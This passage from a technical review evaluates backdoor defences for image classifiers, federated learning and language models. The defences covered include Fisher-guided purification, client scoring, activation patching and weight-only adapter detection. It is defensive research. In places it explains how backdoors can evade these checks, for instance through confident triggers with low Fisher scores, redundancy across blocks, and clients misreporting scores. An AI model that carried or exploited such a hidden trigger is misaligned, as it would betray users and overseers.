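A defender who has found no poisoned samples can't compute the importance ratio, but can still use Fisher information in two situations. With a small set of clean images, the defender can use it to guide fine-tuning that removes the backdoor. When many participants train one model together, the defender can use it to find participants whose data looks unusual. Neither approach reliably identifies which weights the attack altered.

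### The claim that backdoored networks are sharper

Two related papers repair networks using clean images. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023) changes only the last layer. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) extends the repair to the whole network. Both papers start from the claim that training on poisoned data leaves a network in a sharper minimum of the loss than training on clean data does.

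A minimum is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss quickly, and flat if they barely raise it. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights, is the standard tool for measuring this. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the total curvature over all directions.

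Karim and colleagues measured both quantities in CIFAR-10 classifiers. A clean network had a largest eigenvalue of 20.13 and a trace of 129.75. A backdoored network had values of 616.35 and 7,097.69, about 31 and 55 times as high. The gap became clear late in training, once the backdoored network had learned both the ordinary task and the trigger.

Their explanation is that a backdoored network has to fit two conflicting kinds of data. An image of a frog with a white patch differs from the same image without the patch by only a few pixels, yet the network must give the two images different labels. They argue that the network can do this only if its loss is very sensitive to some of its weights.

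### Natural Gradient Fine-tuning

If backdoors are associated with a sharper loss, flattening the loss might remove them. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images does this to some extent. Karim and colleagues fine-tuned a whole CIFAR-10 network on about 500 clean images and cut the success rate of a patch attack from 100% to 4.87%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.96% to 85.92%. When they fine-tuned only the last layer, clean accuracy fell only to 90.17%, but the attack still worked 98.27% of the time.

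Natural Gradient Fine-tuning (NGF) also changes only the last layer, but it takes a different kind of step:

new weights = old weights − α × F⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss)

Here α is the step size and F⁻¹ is the inverse of the last layer's full Fisher matrix, computed on the clean images. A natural-gradient step limits how far the predictions move, rather than how far the weights move as an ordinary gradient step does, so it is larger in directions that hardly affect predictions on clean images. A backdoor that leaves clean accuracy intact probably lies mostly in those directions, which may be why NGF succeeds where ordinary fine-tuning of the same layer fails.

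The loss has a penalty to protect clean accuracy:

loss = cross-entropy on clean images + (η/2) × sum over i of F_i (θ_i − θ̄_i)²

Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss, θ_i is the current value of a weight, and θ̄_i is its value in the backdoored network. F_i is the weight's diagonal Fisher information on the clean images, and η sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is the same as in EWC, with the clean images used in place of the old task's data.

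The update as printed requires inverting the Fisher matrix of the last layer, which has 5,120 weights in the CIFAR-10 network. A matrix built from 500 images, with one gradient per image, has rank at most 500, so it has no inverse. The defender must add a small constant to its diagonal or use an approximation such as K-FAC. The CIFAR-10 matrix is a manageable size, with about 26 million entries. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the last layer has about two million weights, and the full matrix would have about four trillion entries.

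Over 13 attacks on CIFAR-10, NGF lowered attack success by 95.01 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by 3.33 points. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network lowered them by 92.61 and 6.03 points, so NGF's main benefit was that it preserved more clean accuracy. It was also faster, taking 38.3 seconds compared with 78.1. Training the last layer with ordinary steps was less effective, even when run for longer. After 2,500 passes through the clean images, which took about 15 minutes, the patch attack still worked 82.34% of the time.

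### Fisher Information guided Purification

Fisher Information guided Purification (FIP) penalises curvature directly. Computing the Hessian at every training step would take too long, so Karim and colleagues replace its largest eigenvalue with something easier to compute:

largest eigenvalue of the Hessian ≤ trace of the Hessian ≈ trace of the Fisher matrix

The trace of the Fisher matrix is the sum of the diagonal Fisher values, so the defender never needs the entries for pairs of weights. The full loss is

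loss = cross-entropy on clean images + η_F × (sum over i of F_i) + (η_r/2) × sum over i of F̄_i (θ_i − θ̄_i)²

The second term lowers the total Fisher information during training, which should flatten the loss. The third is the same protective penalty as in NGF. Its values, F̄_i, come from the original backdoored network and stay fixed, while the F_i in the second term change with the weights. For CIFAR-10, the settings were η_F = 0.001 and η_r = 5, and training used the gradient of the curvature penalty only every ten steps to save time.

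Both steps in the replacement are imperfect. In the first, the trace exceeds the largest eigenvalue only if negative curvature in other directions doesn't cancel too much of it. The second step is a bigger concern. Its formula uses the dataset's labels, which makes it the empirical Fisher, and the empirical Fisher shrinks as the network becomes more confident. The penalty can therefore fall even when the backdoor is unchanged. In the toy model, raising the ordinary weight from 2 to 3 while keeping the trigger weight fixed cuts the trace on the clean input from 0.014 to 0.002.

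The fast variant of FIP factorises each layer's weight matrix into fixed directions and their strengths, called singular values, and fine-tunes only the strengths. One layer with 819,200 weights, for example, has just 256 singular values. On CIFAR-10, the fast variant cut the average repair time from 91.7 seconds to 20.8, plus 3.63 seconds for the factorisation, with similar results.

### How well purification works

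The table compares FIP with FT-SAM, which also looks for flat minima but doesn't use Fisher information. At each step, FT-SAM searches for a nearby set of weights with a high loss and adjusts the network to reduce that loss. The figures are average decreases in percentage points.

| Dataset | Attacks | Attack success, FIP | Clean accuracy, FIP | Attack success, FT-SAM | Clean accuracy, FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
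| CIFAR-10 | 14 | 95.86 | 2.28 | 94.29 | 4.53 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 11 | 97.51 | 1.47 | 96.07 | 3.58 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 9 | 96.10 | 3.08 | 93.91 | 5.85 |
| ImageNet | 11 | 95.44 | 2.40 | 94.80 | 4.24 |

FIP removed slightly more of the backdoor and did about half as much damage. For the two ImageNet datasets, the averages include only attacks that almost always worked before the repair.

The CIFAR-10 repairs used 500 clean images, but the ImageNet repairs used 3% of the dataset, about 38,000 images, which a defender may find hard to verify as clean. With only ten CIFAR-10 images, one per class, FIP still cut the success rate of a patch attack from 100% to 7.38%, although clean accuracy fell from 92.96% to 83.82%. With 50 images, attack success fell to 5.91% and clean accuracy to 86.82%.

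Even when the attack success rate is low, a network can still mislabel many triggered images. After FIP, the CIFAR-10 networks correctly labeled 86.82% of images with the patch trigger but only 55.18% of images with a trigger of faint wavy stripes, even though the striped trigger had almost stopped producing the attacker's label. Averaged over 12 attacks, networks correctly labeled about 79% of triggered images after FIP and about 76% after ordinary fine-tuning.

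FIP also left more of the backdoor in place with some other kinds of data. On one video dataset, it cut the attack success rate from 81.3% to 12.1%. For one attack on a 3D shape classifier, it cut the rate from 66.0% to 19.4%.

A defender with no known poisoned samples may also be repairing a network that never had a backdoor. When Karim and colleagues applied FIP to clean networks, accuracy fell from 95.21% to 94.10% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.06% to 75.51% on ImageNet. These drops are modest for a precaution, and smaller than those caused by any of the five other defences in the same comparison.

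### What the curvature penalty adds

To see what each penalty contributes, Karim and colleagues removed them one at a time. Averaging their results over eight CIFAR-10 attacks gives:

| Version of FIP | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.7% | 91.9% | – |
| Fast variant without the curvature penalty | 4.6% | 90.0% | 14.4 seconds |
| Fast variant without the protective penalty | 1.4% | 86.9% | 18.6 seconds |
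| Full fast variant | 1.5% | 89.6% | 20.8 seconds |
| Full version, all weights | 1.8% | 89.1% | 91.7 seconds |

Fine-tuning on clean images with only the protective penalty removes most of the backdoor. Adding the curvature penalty lowers attack success by another three percentage points, a useful gain, but deliberately flattening the loss explains only a small part of the repair. The protective penalty has the larger effect on accuracy, raising it by 2.7 points.

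### Why purification does not locate the backdoor

FIP uses Fisher values computed from clean images to determine which weights to protect. It doesn't determine whether a particular weight belongs to the backdoor. As with pruning, a low score on clean data alone isn't enough to identify a backdoor weight.

A defender could list the weights that purification changed most, but some of those changes would come from fitting a few hundred clean images and others from the penalties. The fast variant makes such a list even harder to interpret, because changing one singular value usually changes many weights in the layer.

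The toy model shows why purification can't rely on clean data alone to find a trigger weight. On the clean input, the trigger feature is zero, so the trigger weight affects neither the cross-entropy nor either penalty. FIP would leave it at 6, and the attack would still work. The fast variant would also fail, because the model's two weights form a matrix with a single singular value, and the variant can only scale both weights by the same factor. The output on the triggered input, −2 + 6 = 4, would stay positive at any scale above zero.

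Purification works on real networks, so their backdoors probably share many weights with ordinary features, and fine-tuning those features disrupts the backdoor. If so, an attacker could make purification harder by keeping the backdoor in weights that clean images never use. An importance ratio would find such weights easily if the defender had some poisoned samples.

### Is a backdoored network really sharper?

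Karim and colleagues measured higher curvature in several backdoored networks, and the differences are too large to dismiss as chance. It is less clear that the backdoor itself causes the higher curvature, or that reducing the curvature is what removes the backdoor.

Purification makes networks much flatter than a clean network. After FIP, the largest eigenvalue for the patch attack was 2.79, compared with 20.13 for the clean network, yet the clean network was more accurate. Adversarial neuron pruning, a defence that doesn't aim for low curvature, also reduced the eigenvalue to 8.42. Low curvature may therefore be a side effect of fitting a small clean dataset. As a control, fine-tuning a clean network in the same way would show whether its curvature falls as far.

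The two papers also don't provide independent confirmation. They give identical curvature and attack success figures for networks purified by NGF and by FIP, although NGF changes the last layer and FIP changes the whole network. They also describe the measurements differently. The 2023 paper measures curvature on clean training data, while the 2024 paper's appendix describes training data that includes triggered images under their true labels.

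The choice of images used to measure sharpness could matter a great deal. A backdoored network makes confident errors on triggered images when scored against their true labels. In a deep network, part of the Hessian grows with the size of such errors, so the loss could look sharp on these images even if it is flat on clean data. The measured sharpness would then be another sign that the attack works, and a defender with only clean images couldn't observe it.

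The theoretical support is weaker than the measurements. The 2024 paper proves that the upper limit on curvature is higher for a backdoored network, but the curvature itself may not be higher where training stops. The proof also assumes that a small group of weights is especially sensitive to the trigger, so it can't be evidence that such a group exists.

Karim and colleagues also tested a more careful attacker, who penalised curvature while training the backdoored network. With a weak penalty, the attack still worked 95.87% of the time and clean accuracy barely changed. With the strongest penalty, it worked 76.04% of the time. An attacker can therefore limit sharpness and keep most of the backdoor's effect. FIP still cut attack success to between 3.61% and 6.95% in these networks, which suggests that the defence doesn't depend on the backdoor being sharp.

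### Other measures of curvature

The earlier study *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) found that a classifier needs a considerably more complex decision function to learn a backdoor, and that strong regularisation, which limits this complexity, can prevent the attack without much loss of accuracy. This result is related to the sharpness claim but doesn't confirm it, because a complex decision function is not the same as a sharp minimum.

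Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, review conflicting findings about curvature in the weights and argue for measuring curvature in the input instead, meaning how sharply the loss curves as the pixels change and the weights stay fixed. In a simple classifier of handwritten digits, poisoning raised the largest curvature eigenvalue only marginally for the weights but substantially for the input.

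The reason is easiest to see in linear models, where the Hessian for the weights depends mainly on the training inputs. A small trigger on a small share of the images hardly changes those inputs as a whole. But the Hessian for the input depends on the model's weights, and a successful attack puts large weights on the trigger pixels. In one experiment, the researchers put a small cross on 10% of the digits other than zero and labelled them zero. The direction of greatest input curvature clearly showed the cross.

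This measure also has limits. When Granziol and Flynn lowered the share of poisoned images used to train a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the unusually large eigenvalue disappeared well before the backdoor stopped working. Their theory covers linear regression, and they tested only triggers that are the same in every image. They also found that stronger regularisation tended to help the attack at moderate settings. *Backdoor Learning Curves* would suggest the opposite, but the two studies used different models and ranges of regularisation. Weights that an attacker edits directly need not produce sharp curvature.

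Wu (2026), in *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs*, puts forward the hypothesis that poisoned datasets give lower ratios of Fisher traces. Wu presents the paper as a preliminary discussion, so this is best treated as a proposal to test. At first sight it contradicts the claim that backdoored networks are sharper, but the two statements may concern different quantities. The toy model shows how much the answer depends on what the defender measures. Here the clean model has the same ordinary weight of 2 and a trigger weight of 0:

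| Quantity | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian for the weights, clean input | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Trace of the Hessian for the weights, triggered input | 0.21 | 0.035 |
| Trace of the empirical Fisher, triggered input with the attacker's label | 1.55 | 0.0006 |
| Trace of the empirical Fisher, triggered input with its true label | 0.03 | 1.93 |
| Trace of the Hessian for the input, clean input | 0.42 | 4.2 |

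The same backdoor can make the model look unchanged, flatter or sharper, depending on how curvature is measured. The Fisher trace is low when computed with the attacker's label because the model has learned the poisoned answer with confidence, which would fit Wu's hypothesis. It is high when computed with the true label, which resembles the measurement in the FIP appendix. A curvature figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the inputs, the labels and whether the derivatives are with respect to weights or pixels.

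None of this evidence supports using curvature to test for backdoors when the defender has only clean images. Curvature also varies with the architecture and training settings, and the defender usually has no version of the network trained without the backdoor to compare it with.

### Comparing clients in federated learning

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train copies of one model on their own data. A server combines their updates into a new shared model without seeing the data, and this repeats over many rounds. A malicious client can train on triggered samples and send an update that contains a backdoor. The server has no poisoned samples to examine, but it can compare one client with another.

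Many defences look for clients whose updates differ sharply from the rest. This works best when most clients are honest and their data is similar. In heterogeneous federated learning, where data varies a lot between clients, honest updates can also differ sharply. In *Fisher Calibration for Backdoor-Robust Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Huang, Ye and colleagues propose instead comparing which parameters are important for each client.

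Their method, Self-Driven Fisher Calibration (SDFC), requires a small clean validation set that represents the data on which the shared model should work. Each round has the following steps:

1. Each client trains the shared model on its own data, then computes every parameter's diagonal Fisher information on that data.
2. The server collects the trained models and these scores. It computes a second set of scores for each client's model on the clean validation set.
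3. For every parameter, the server takes the absolute difference between the two scores, H_i = |F_i(client's data) − F_i(validation set)|.
4. The server adds up the differences for each client, then rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result T.
5. The server averages the clients' models, giving each client a weight proportional to σ(−T), where σ is a function that makes the weight smaller as T rises.
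6. In the next round, each client adds a penalty to its loss: λ × sum over i of H_i × (change in parameter i since the previous round)².

The penalty in step 6 resembles EWC, but it holds a parameter still if that parameter is either more or less important on the client's data than on clean data. This should make it harder for local training to strengthen a trigger weight, although it may also prevent an honest client from learning something new.

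The reweighting in step 5 is fairly mild. If σ is the standard sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the most suspicious client gets 54% as much weight as the least suspicious one. Suppose three of ten clients are malicious and all have T = 1, while the honest ones have T = 0. The malicious clients' combined share of the average falls from 30% to about 19%. That would weaken a backdoor, but an attacker could compensate by sending a larger update, so much of the protection has to come from the penalty.

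### Results and weak points of the federated scores

Huang and colleagues tested SDFC on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10. The attackers pasted a pattern onto part of an image and changed its label. One experiment compared squared derivatives, which the empirical Fisher uses, with absolute derivatives. Probably 30% of the clients in that experiment were malicious. The failure rate is the share of triggered images that the model does not assign to the attacker's class.

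| Dataset | Clean accuracy, absolute | Backdoor failure rate, absolute | Clean accuracy, squared | Backdoor failure rate, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87.82% | 87.29% | 97.92% | 88.01% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.60% | 82.65% | 84.30% | 88.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.98% | 92.74% | 58.73% | 70.12% |

On CIFAR-10, the absolute version seems to resist the backdoor better, but its clean accuracy is only 24%, and a model that misclassifies most ordinary images will often fail to predict the attacker's chosen label too. The squared version is much more useful, yet the backdoor still works on about 30% of triggered images. These figures compare only the two versions of the defence, so they don't show how much either improves on an undefended model.

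SDFC also takes the difference between scores, where dampening takes their ratio, so it is less sensitive to a trigger weight. A weight that scores 0.001 on a client's data and zero on clean data would have an infinite ratio, but it adds only 0.001 to the client's total. A small difference in the score of a parameter that matters for all images can easily outweigh that. The total therefore measures how unusual a client's data is, but it is little help in identifying which weights contain a backdoor.

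Clients compute their own scores and apply their own penalty, so a malicious client could avoid part of the defence by reporting scores that match the clean data and leaving out the penalty. The server would need to check the scores independently, which is difficult when it can't see the client's data.

### Finding outliers without a validation set

The same group's other method, Fisher Discrepancy Cluster and Rescale (FDCR), aims to identify the malicious clients. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Disparities Dissection for Backdoor Defense in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, present it as an alternative to defences that need similar data across clients or a validation set. It has four main steps:

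1. Use Fisher information to score how important each parameter is for each client's local data.
2. Reweight the client's parameter updates by these scores.
3. Compare the reweighted updates across clients, and treat those with large discrepancies as coming from backdoor attackers.
4. Rescale the updates so that important parameters contribute more to the shared model and unimportant ones contribute less.

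Reweighting matters because a large network has many parameters whose changes are mostly noise. Suppose two honest clients' updates differ by 0.01 in each of 10,000 unimportant parameters, so the squared distance between them is 1. An attacker's update has the same noise plus a change of 0.5 in one trigger parameter, which raises the squared distance only to 1.25. If differences in the unimportant parameters are multiplied by 0.01 before squaring and the difference in the trigger parameter is multiplied by 1, the squared distances become 0.0001 and about 0.25, which makes the attacker easy to distinguish.

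The example assumes that the trigger weight has a high score on the attacker's data. But a very confident backdoor can have tiny empirical Fisher information on its own poisoned samples, and reweighting would then hide the change that is most important to detect. If any attacker escapes detection, rescaling important parameters could also strengthen the attacker's contribution along with everyone else's.

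Huang and colleagues report that the method worked in experiments across several heterogeneous settings. A server operator would still need to test it with the expected share of malicious clients, because outliers are much harder to define when attackers are numerous.

### Unusual but honest clients

An honest client can look like an attacker because its data is different. The model at a hospital that treats a rare disease will rely on different parameters from the model at a general hospital, and the model on a phone whose user writes in a minority language will differ from those on most other phones. Excluding these clients would make the shared model worse for the people whose data is already scarce.

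This can happen even in the toy model. Suppose two clients have the weights (2, 6), and the validation set contains only the clean input (1, 0). The malicious client has 80% clean inputs and 20% triggered ones with the attacker's label. The honest client has only fainter examples of class 1, with the input (0.5, 0). With the empirical Fisher, the total difference is 0.0028 for the malicious client and 0.0039 for the honest one, so SDFC would give the honest client less weight.

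Huang and colleagues accept that honest clients with very unusual data can differ greatly from the validation set, as attackers do. SDFC therefore keeps every client rather than firmly deciding which are malicious, but it gives the unusual ones less influence and restrains the parameters on which they differ from the validation set. In their view, both kinds of client pull the model away from the data on which it should work, so the same correction helps with both.

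This is reasonable if the validation set represents everyone the model should serve. If the set leaves out the rare disease, SDFC will treat knowledge of that disease as a distortion. Adding a few trusted examples from each group of clients would reduce the problem, if the groups are known in advance.

FDCR relies on the stronger assumption that honest but unusual data and triggered data produce distinct patterns of parameter importance. This is plausible when several attackers share a trigger, because their importance scores should rise on the same few parameters, while differences caused by honest data should vary from client to client. It is less convincing for a single attacker, or for a group of honest clients with the same unusual data. Because FDCR labels outliers as attackers, it could mistakenly exclude an honest client from the training round, whereas SDFC would only reduce that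 client's influence.

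## Locating backdoors in language models

A defender can compute importance ratios for a language model much as they would for an image classifier, but the resulting list of weights is harder to trust and use. Most researchers instead look for larger units, such as whole modules, or compare the suspect model with the base model it was built from.

### Why single-weight scores become harder to use

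Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward module, or MLP, which processes each position separately. The text enters as tokens, which are words or word fragments, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token.

In a model with a billion parameters, the top 0.1% of importance ratios includes a million weights. The model also has so many abilities that any practical comparison set will miss some. If the discovered poisoned prompts are mostly about cooking and the comparison set contains few recipes, weights used for cooking text will get high ratios. A defender can reduce this problem by comparing each triggered prompt with the same prompt without the trigger.

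The output is harder to score too. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, point out that a classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, while a language model produces a whole sequence of tokens. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If the defender samples replies from the model, the diagonal Fisher information for parameter i is

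F_i = sum over positions t of the average of (s_t,i)²

where s_t,i is the derivative of the log-probability of the token at position t. Products between different positions average to zero and drop out. They don't drop out if the defender uses fixed replies from the dataset, as the empirical Fisher does. In that case, as with batches of images, squaring before or after adding the derivatives can give very different scores.

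Averaging scores over a long reply can also hide the tokens that matter. Suppose a trigger makes the model answer every request with the same 50-token refusal. The trigger mainly determines the first token, and the rest follow from the text so far. A weight that scores 0.05 at the first token and zero afterwards averages only 0.001 per token. Scoring only the opening tokens would help here, but not with a backdoor Li and Kim also tested, which inserts one malicious line in the middle of a program.

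### Influence, necessity and sufficiency

Redundancy also makes backdoors harder to locate, because a large model can contain several parts that do the same job. Fisher information measures a weight's influence, meaning how much the output changes when the weight changes slightly. A part is necessary if the backdoor fails without it, and sufficient if the backdoor still works after all its other parts are removed.

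The toy model shows how far these properties can diverge. On the triggered input, the ordinary weight contributes −2 to the output, and the attack works if the total is above zero. Here the single trigger weight of 6 gives way to other arrangements:

| Trigger weights | Fisher information of each | Is each one necessary? | Is each one sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 6 | 0.018 | Yes | Yes |
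| Two of 6 | 0.000045 | No | Yes |
| Two of 1.5 | 0.197 | Yes | No |
| Three of 1.5 | 0.070 | No | No |

The arrangement with a complete spare copy has by far the lowest Fisher information, because the spare makes the model more confident. In the arrangement with three weights of 1.5, the attack still works after any one weight is deleted, and no single weight can produce it alone. A defender who tests one weight at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that none of the three matters.

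### Choosing modules to repair

In *Curvature-Guided Module Localization for Low-Rank Detoxification of Backdoored Large Language Models*, Raftari, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) combine activation patching with Fisher and K-FAC curvature analysis to find the modules, rather than single weights, that pass on the trigger's effect. They then repair only the most influential modules.

Activation patching tests a module by swapping its output between two runs:

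1. Run the model on a prompt without the trigger and store the module's output.
2. Run it on the same prompt with the trigger, but replace the module's output with the stored one.
3. Measure how much less likely the attacker's response becomes.

A large drop means the module's output carried the trigger's effect. The reverse swap, from the triggered run into the clean one, tests whether that output is enough to cause the attacker's response. Adding a trigger shifts the positions of later tokens, so the defender needs to line up the two runs, for instance by putting a harmless phrase of the same length in the clean prompt.

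In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) studied a Qwen 2.5 classifier with 1.5 billion parameters that labels prompts as attacks or harmless. The backdoor's trigger made it label attacks as harmless. Patching the down projection, the matrix that writes each MLP's output, in the middle-to-late layers cut the response to the trigger from 73.3% to 3.3%. Patching the gate projection, one of two matrices that read the MLP's input, cut it to 10.0%, although poisoning had enlarged the gate projection's weights the most. As in the experiments of Sivapiromrat and colleagues, the largest weight change was not the best guide to what the backdoor depended on.

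Patching requires a separate run for each module, whereas K-FAC can cover all of them in one pass over the data. Multiplying the diagonal sums of K-FAC's two matrices gives the total estimated curvature for a weight matrix, which a defender could use to rank modules. A high total may only mean that the model relies on the module for all text, so patching is a useful second test.

A low-rank repair corrects a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. For a 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 33,000 adjustable numbers instead of 4.2 million. Raftari and colleagues tested their repair on poisoned versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with triggers at the beginning, middle or end of ordinary prompts. They report that it substantially suppressed the malicious responses and preserved normal behaviour, and suggest treating backdoor removal as a localised repair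 problem.

Such a repair can succeed even if the backdoor is not stored in the repaired modules, because blocking the trigger's signal anywhere along its path can stop the attack.

Where and how a low-rank correction acts probably matters more than its rank. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains such corrections and leaves the original weights fixed, but LoRA training on clean data is notably bad at removing backdoors. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen attribute this mainly to corrections that are far weaker than the original weights and still overlap with directions sensitive to the trigger. Using triggered prompts to choose which modules to correct might help with the overlap.

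### Removing the poisoned updates

Li and Kim's experiments suggest that a backdoor can be spread across too many modules to remove by repairing only a few. They poisoned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 blocks, then undid parts of the resulting weight change. Undoing a module's update restores the weights it had before poisoning, so the module still functions normally.

| Change to the poisoned model | Does the backdoor still work? |
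|---|---|
| Remove all attention updates | Yes |
| Remove all MLP updates | No |
| Remove MLP updates from fewer than 12 consecutive blocks | Yes |
| Remove MLP updates from 12 or more consecutive blocks | No |
| Remove MLP updates from 4 to 6 blocks, and attention updates too | No |
| Shuffle the MLP updates between blocks | Yes |

The attention updates were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the backdoor, though they made it harder to remove. The MLP updates were necessary as a group, but those in any single short run of blocks were not.

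Li and Kim conclude that any single updated block can activate the backdoor. Their results count against this, because removing the updates from 12 blocks stopped the backdoor even though the other 20 blocks kept theirs. A better explanation is that many blocks make partial contributions, and the total is more than enough to activate the backdoor, as with the three weights of 1.5.

This finding seems to contradict the assumption behind dampening, that a backdoor depends on a few parameters. But a backdoor can be spread over many blocks and still occupy only a small part of each. Li and Kim's repair method relies on something like this. It looks for suspicious channels, each of which is one hidden unit of an MLP together with its incoming and outgoing weights:

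1. Train six new backdoors into copies of the suspect model, each with a different trigger, behaviour and set of clean examples.
2. For each one, train another copy on the same clean examples without the poison, and subtract its weights from those of the backdoored copy.
3. Score each channel by the average size of these differences, plus a small bonus if they point in similar directions.
4. Reset the top 3% of channels to random values, then fine-tune on about 200 clean examples.

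Across five attacks that made the model refuse harmless requests, the method cut the average success rate from 82.01% to 6.67%. Fine-tuning alone left it at 82.66%, so resetting the channels was essential. The method was less effective on the 13-billion-parameter version, where resetting 8% of channels cut the rate from 84.75% to 26.46%.

The method doesn't need the real trigger or a clean model, but it may need a good guess about the attacker's goal. When Li and Kim chose channels using backdoors that made the model hostile, the repair also worked on other triggers for hostility. On a backdoor that caused refusals, the same repair lowered the success rate only from 98.84% to 84.26%, while a repair based on channels chosen using refusal backdoors lowered it to 7.54%. The important channels therefore seem to depend partly on the behaviour the backdoor causes.

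How small a role attention plays also varies between models. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, one attack still succeeded 53.27% of the time after 40% of the MLP channels and two attention heads (the parallel units of an attention module) were suppressed in a LoRA update. Suppressing eight heads with the same share of channels reduced its success rate to 8.12%.

### Do early layers matter most?

Lamparth and Reuel (2023) found in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* that early-layer MLPs mattered most in smaller models. They trained GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters, 24 layers) to produce toxic text after a three-word trigger. They then replaced one module's output at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger, a test called mean ablation. They measured success as the average probability of toxicity given by a separate classifier.

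The original score was 29%. Ablating the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered it to between 13% and 19%, while ablating anything after layer 8 had little effect. Ablating the first layer's MLP reduced the score to zero, but the model could no longer write coherent text. Ablating the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together still left 12%, so the backdoor was somewhat redundant even in this small model.

In a second experiment, Lamparth and Reuel froze one MLP at a time during the poisoned training, so the attack could not alter it. Freezing the MLP in layer 13, 16 or 22 lowered the final toxicity score to between 12% and 14%, about as much as freezing layer 2. Ablating the later layers after training had little effect on the backdoor, but freezing them during training weakened it. One explanation is that freezing a layer changes how training builds the whole backdoor, so the result is poor evidence of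 where an existing backdoor is.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, also found that early layers were important to the backdoor and that it was redundant across layers. In three small poisoned models, restoring layers to their base values from the bottom up stopped the backdoor only after 7, 9 and 15 layers. No group of four adjacent layers was necessary for the backdoor to work.

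These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments intervened differently. Lamparth and Reuel used mean ablation, which removes everything a module does, including ordinary processing that the trigger's signal passes through. Li and Kim removed only what poisoning had changed. An unaltered early layer that helps recognise the trigger could therefore look essential in Lamparth and Reuel's test and irrelevant in Li and Kim's.

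Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in its current weights, which doesn't establish whether the backdoor needs a particular module. A module can have high Fisher information on triggered prompts even if the backdoor works without it. The backdoor may also depend on a group of modules that each have low Fisher information. If ranking modules by Fisher information and by ablation gives different results, that alone doesn't show that either ranking is wrong.

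Some real differences probably remain. Li and Kim report that removing early-layer updates was not enough in their chat-trained, 7-billion-parameter model. Lamparth and Reuel tested a much weaker backdoor than most of Li and Kim's, and caution that their results may not generalise to stronger attacks or larger models. The effects of size, training and attack strength cannot be separated in these experiments because all three vary together.

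### What K-FAC reveals about memorised text

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used K-FAC to separate a model's memorised text from its general abilities. Like a backdoor search, their method looks for behaviour that ordinary inputs rarely trigger.

They ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 language models and built K-FAC's two matrices for each MLP weight matrix. They sampled the labels from the model's predictions, so this approximates the model Fisher and not the empirical one. The calculation splits a weight matrix into components, each with an estimated curvature:

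curvature of component (i, j) = λ_i × μ_j

Here λ_i is the strength of the i-th direction among the output derivatives, and μ_j is the strength of the j-th direction among the inputs. Each component usually involves every weight in the matrix, so the result is a set of directions rather than a list of suspicious weights.

Components that many inputs use have high average curvature. A memorised passage may be very sensitive to its own direction, but other passages use different directions, so each direction has low average curvature. Merullo and colleagues therefore kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They edited the gate and up projections in three of the 7-billion-parameter model's 32 layers.

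| Ability | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recitation of memorised training text | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Exact recitation of famous quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Logical reasoning | 100% of original score | 95–106% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 100% of original score | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 100% of original score | 66–74% |

A simpler edit that used only the weights did about as well on recitation, at 3.0% and 17.5%. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images. Both edits cut memorised answers from 81.6% to 3.5%, but K-FAC restored the correct label on 66.5% of those images and the simpler edit on 58.9%.

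The main experiments don't test whether the edit would remove a backdoor, but results from the toy model suggest it might. With 1% poison in the comparison set, the toy model's ordinary weight has 99.8% of the total Fisher information, so keeping the top 60% would delete the trigger weight. A real backdoor that ordinary text hardly uses could likewise fall among the low-curvature components.

But unlike a memorised passage, a backdoor is one rule shared by many samples. It may also use high-curvature components that recognise ordinary words. Editing three layers might not be enough, given how many blocks Li and Kim had to restore.

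Low curvature on ordinary text, like low scores for single weights, would not be enough to identify a backdoor. The damage to arithmetic and factual recall shows that useful abilities also depend on low-curvature components.

### Detecting poisoned adapters

If the base model is public, a defender can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and study the difference without any prompts that contain the trigger. This is especially easy with LoRA adapters, since an adapter file contains only the change to the weights.

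In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) expected a backdoor to concentrate an adapter's weight changes in a few strong directions. The singular values of a weight-change matrix measure the strength of each direction. For each of the four attention matrices in layer 21, they calculated five statistics, including the largest singular value, its share of the total and how evenly the strengths are spread. A simple classifier used these 20 numbers to label the adapter clean or poisoned.

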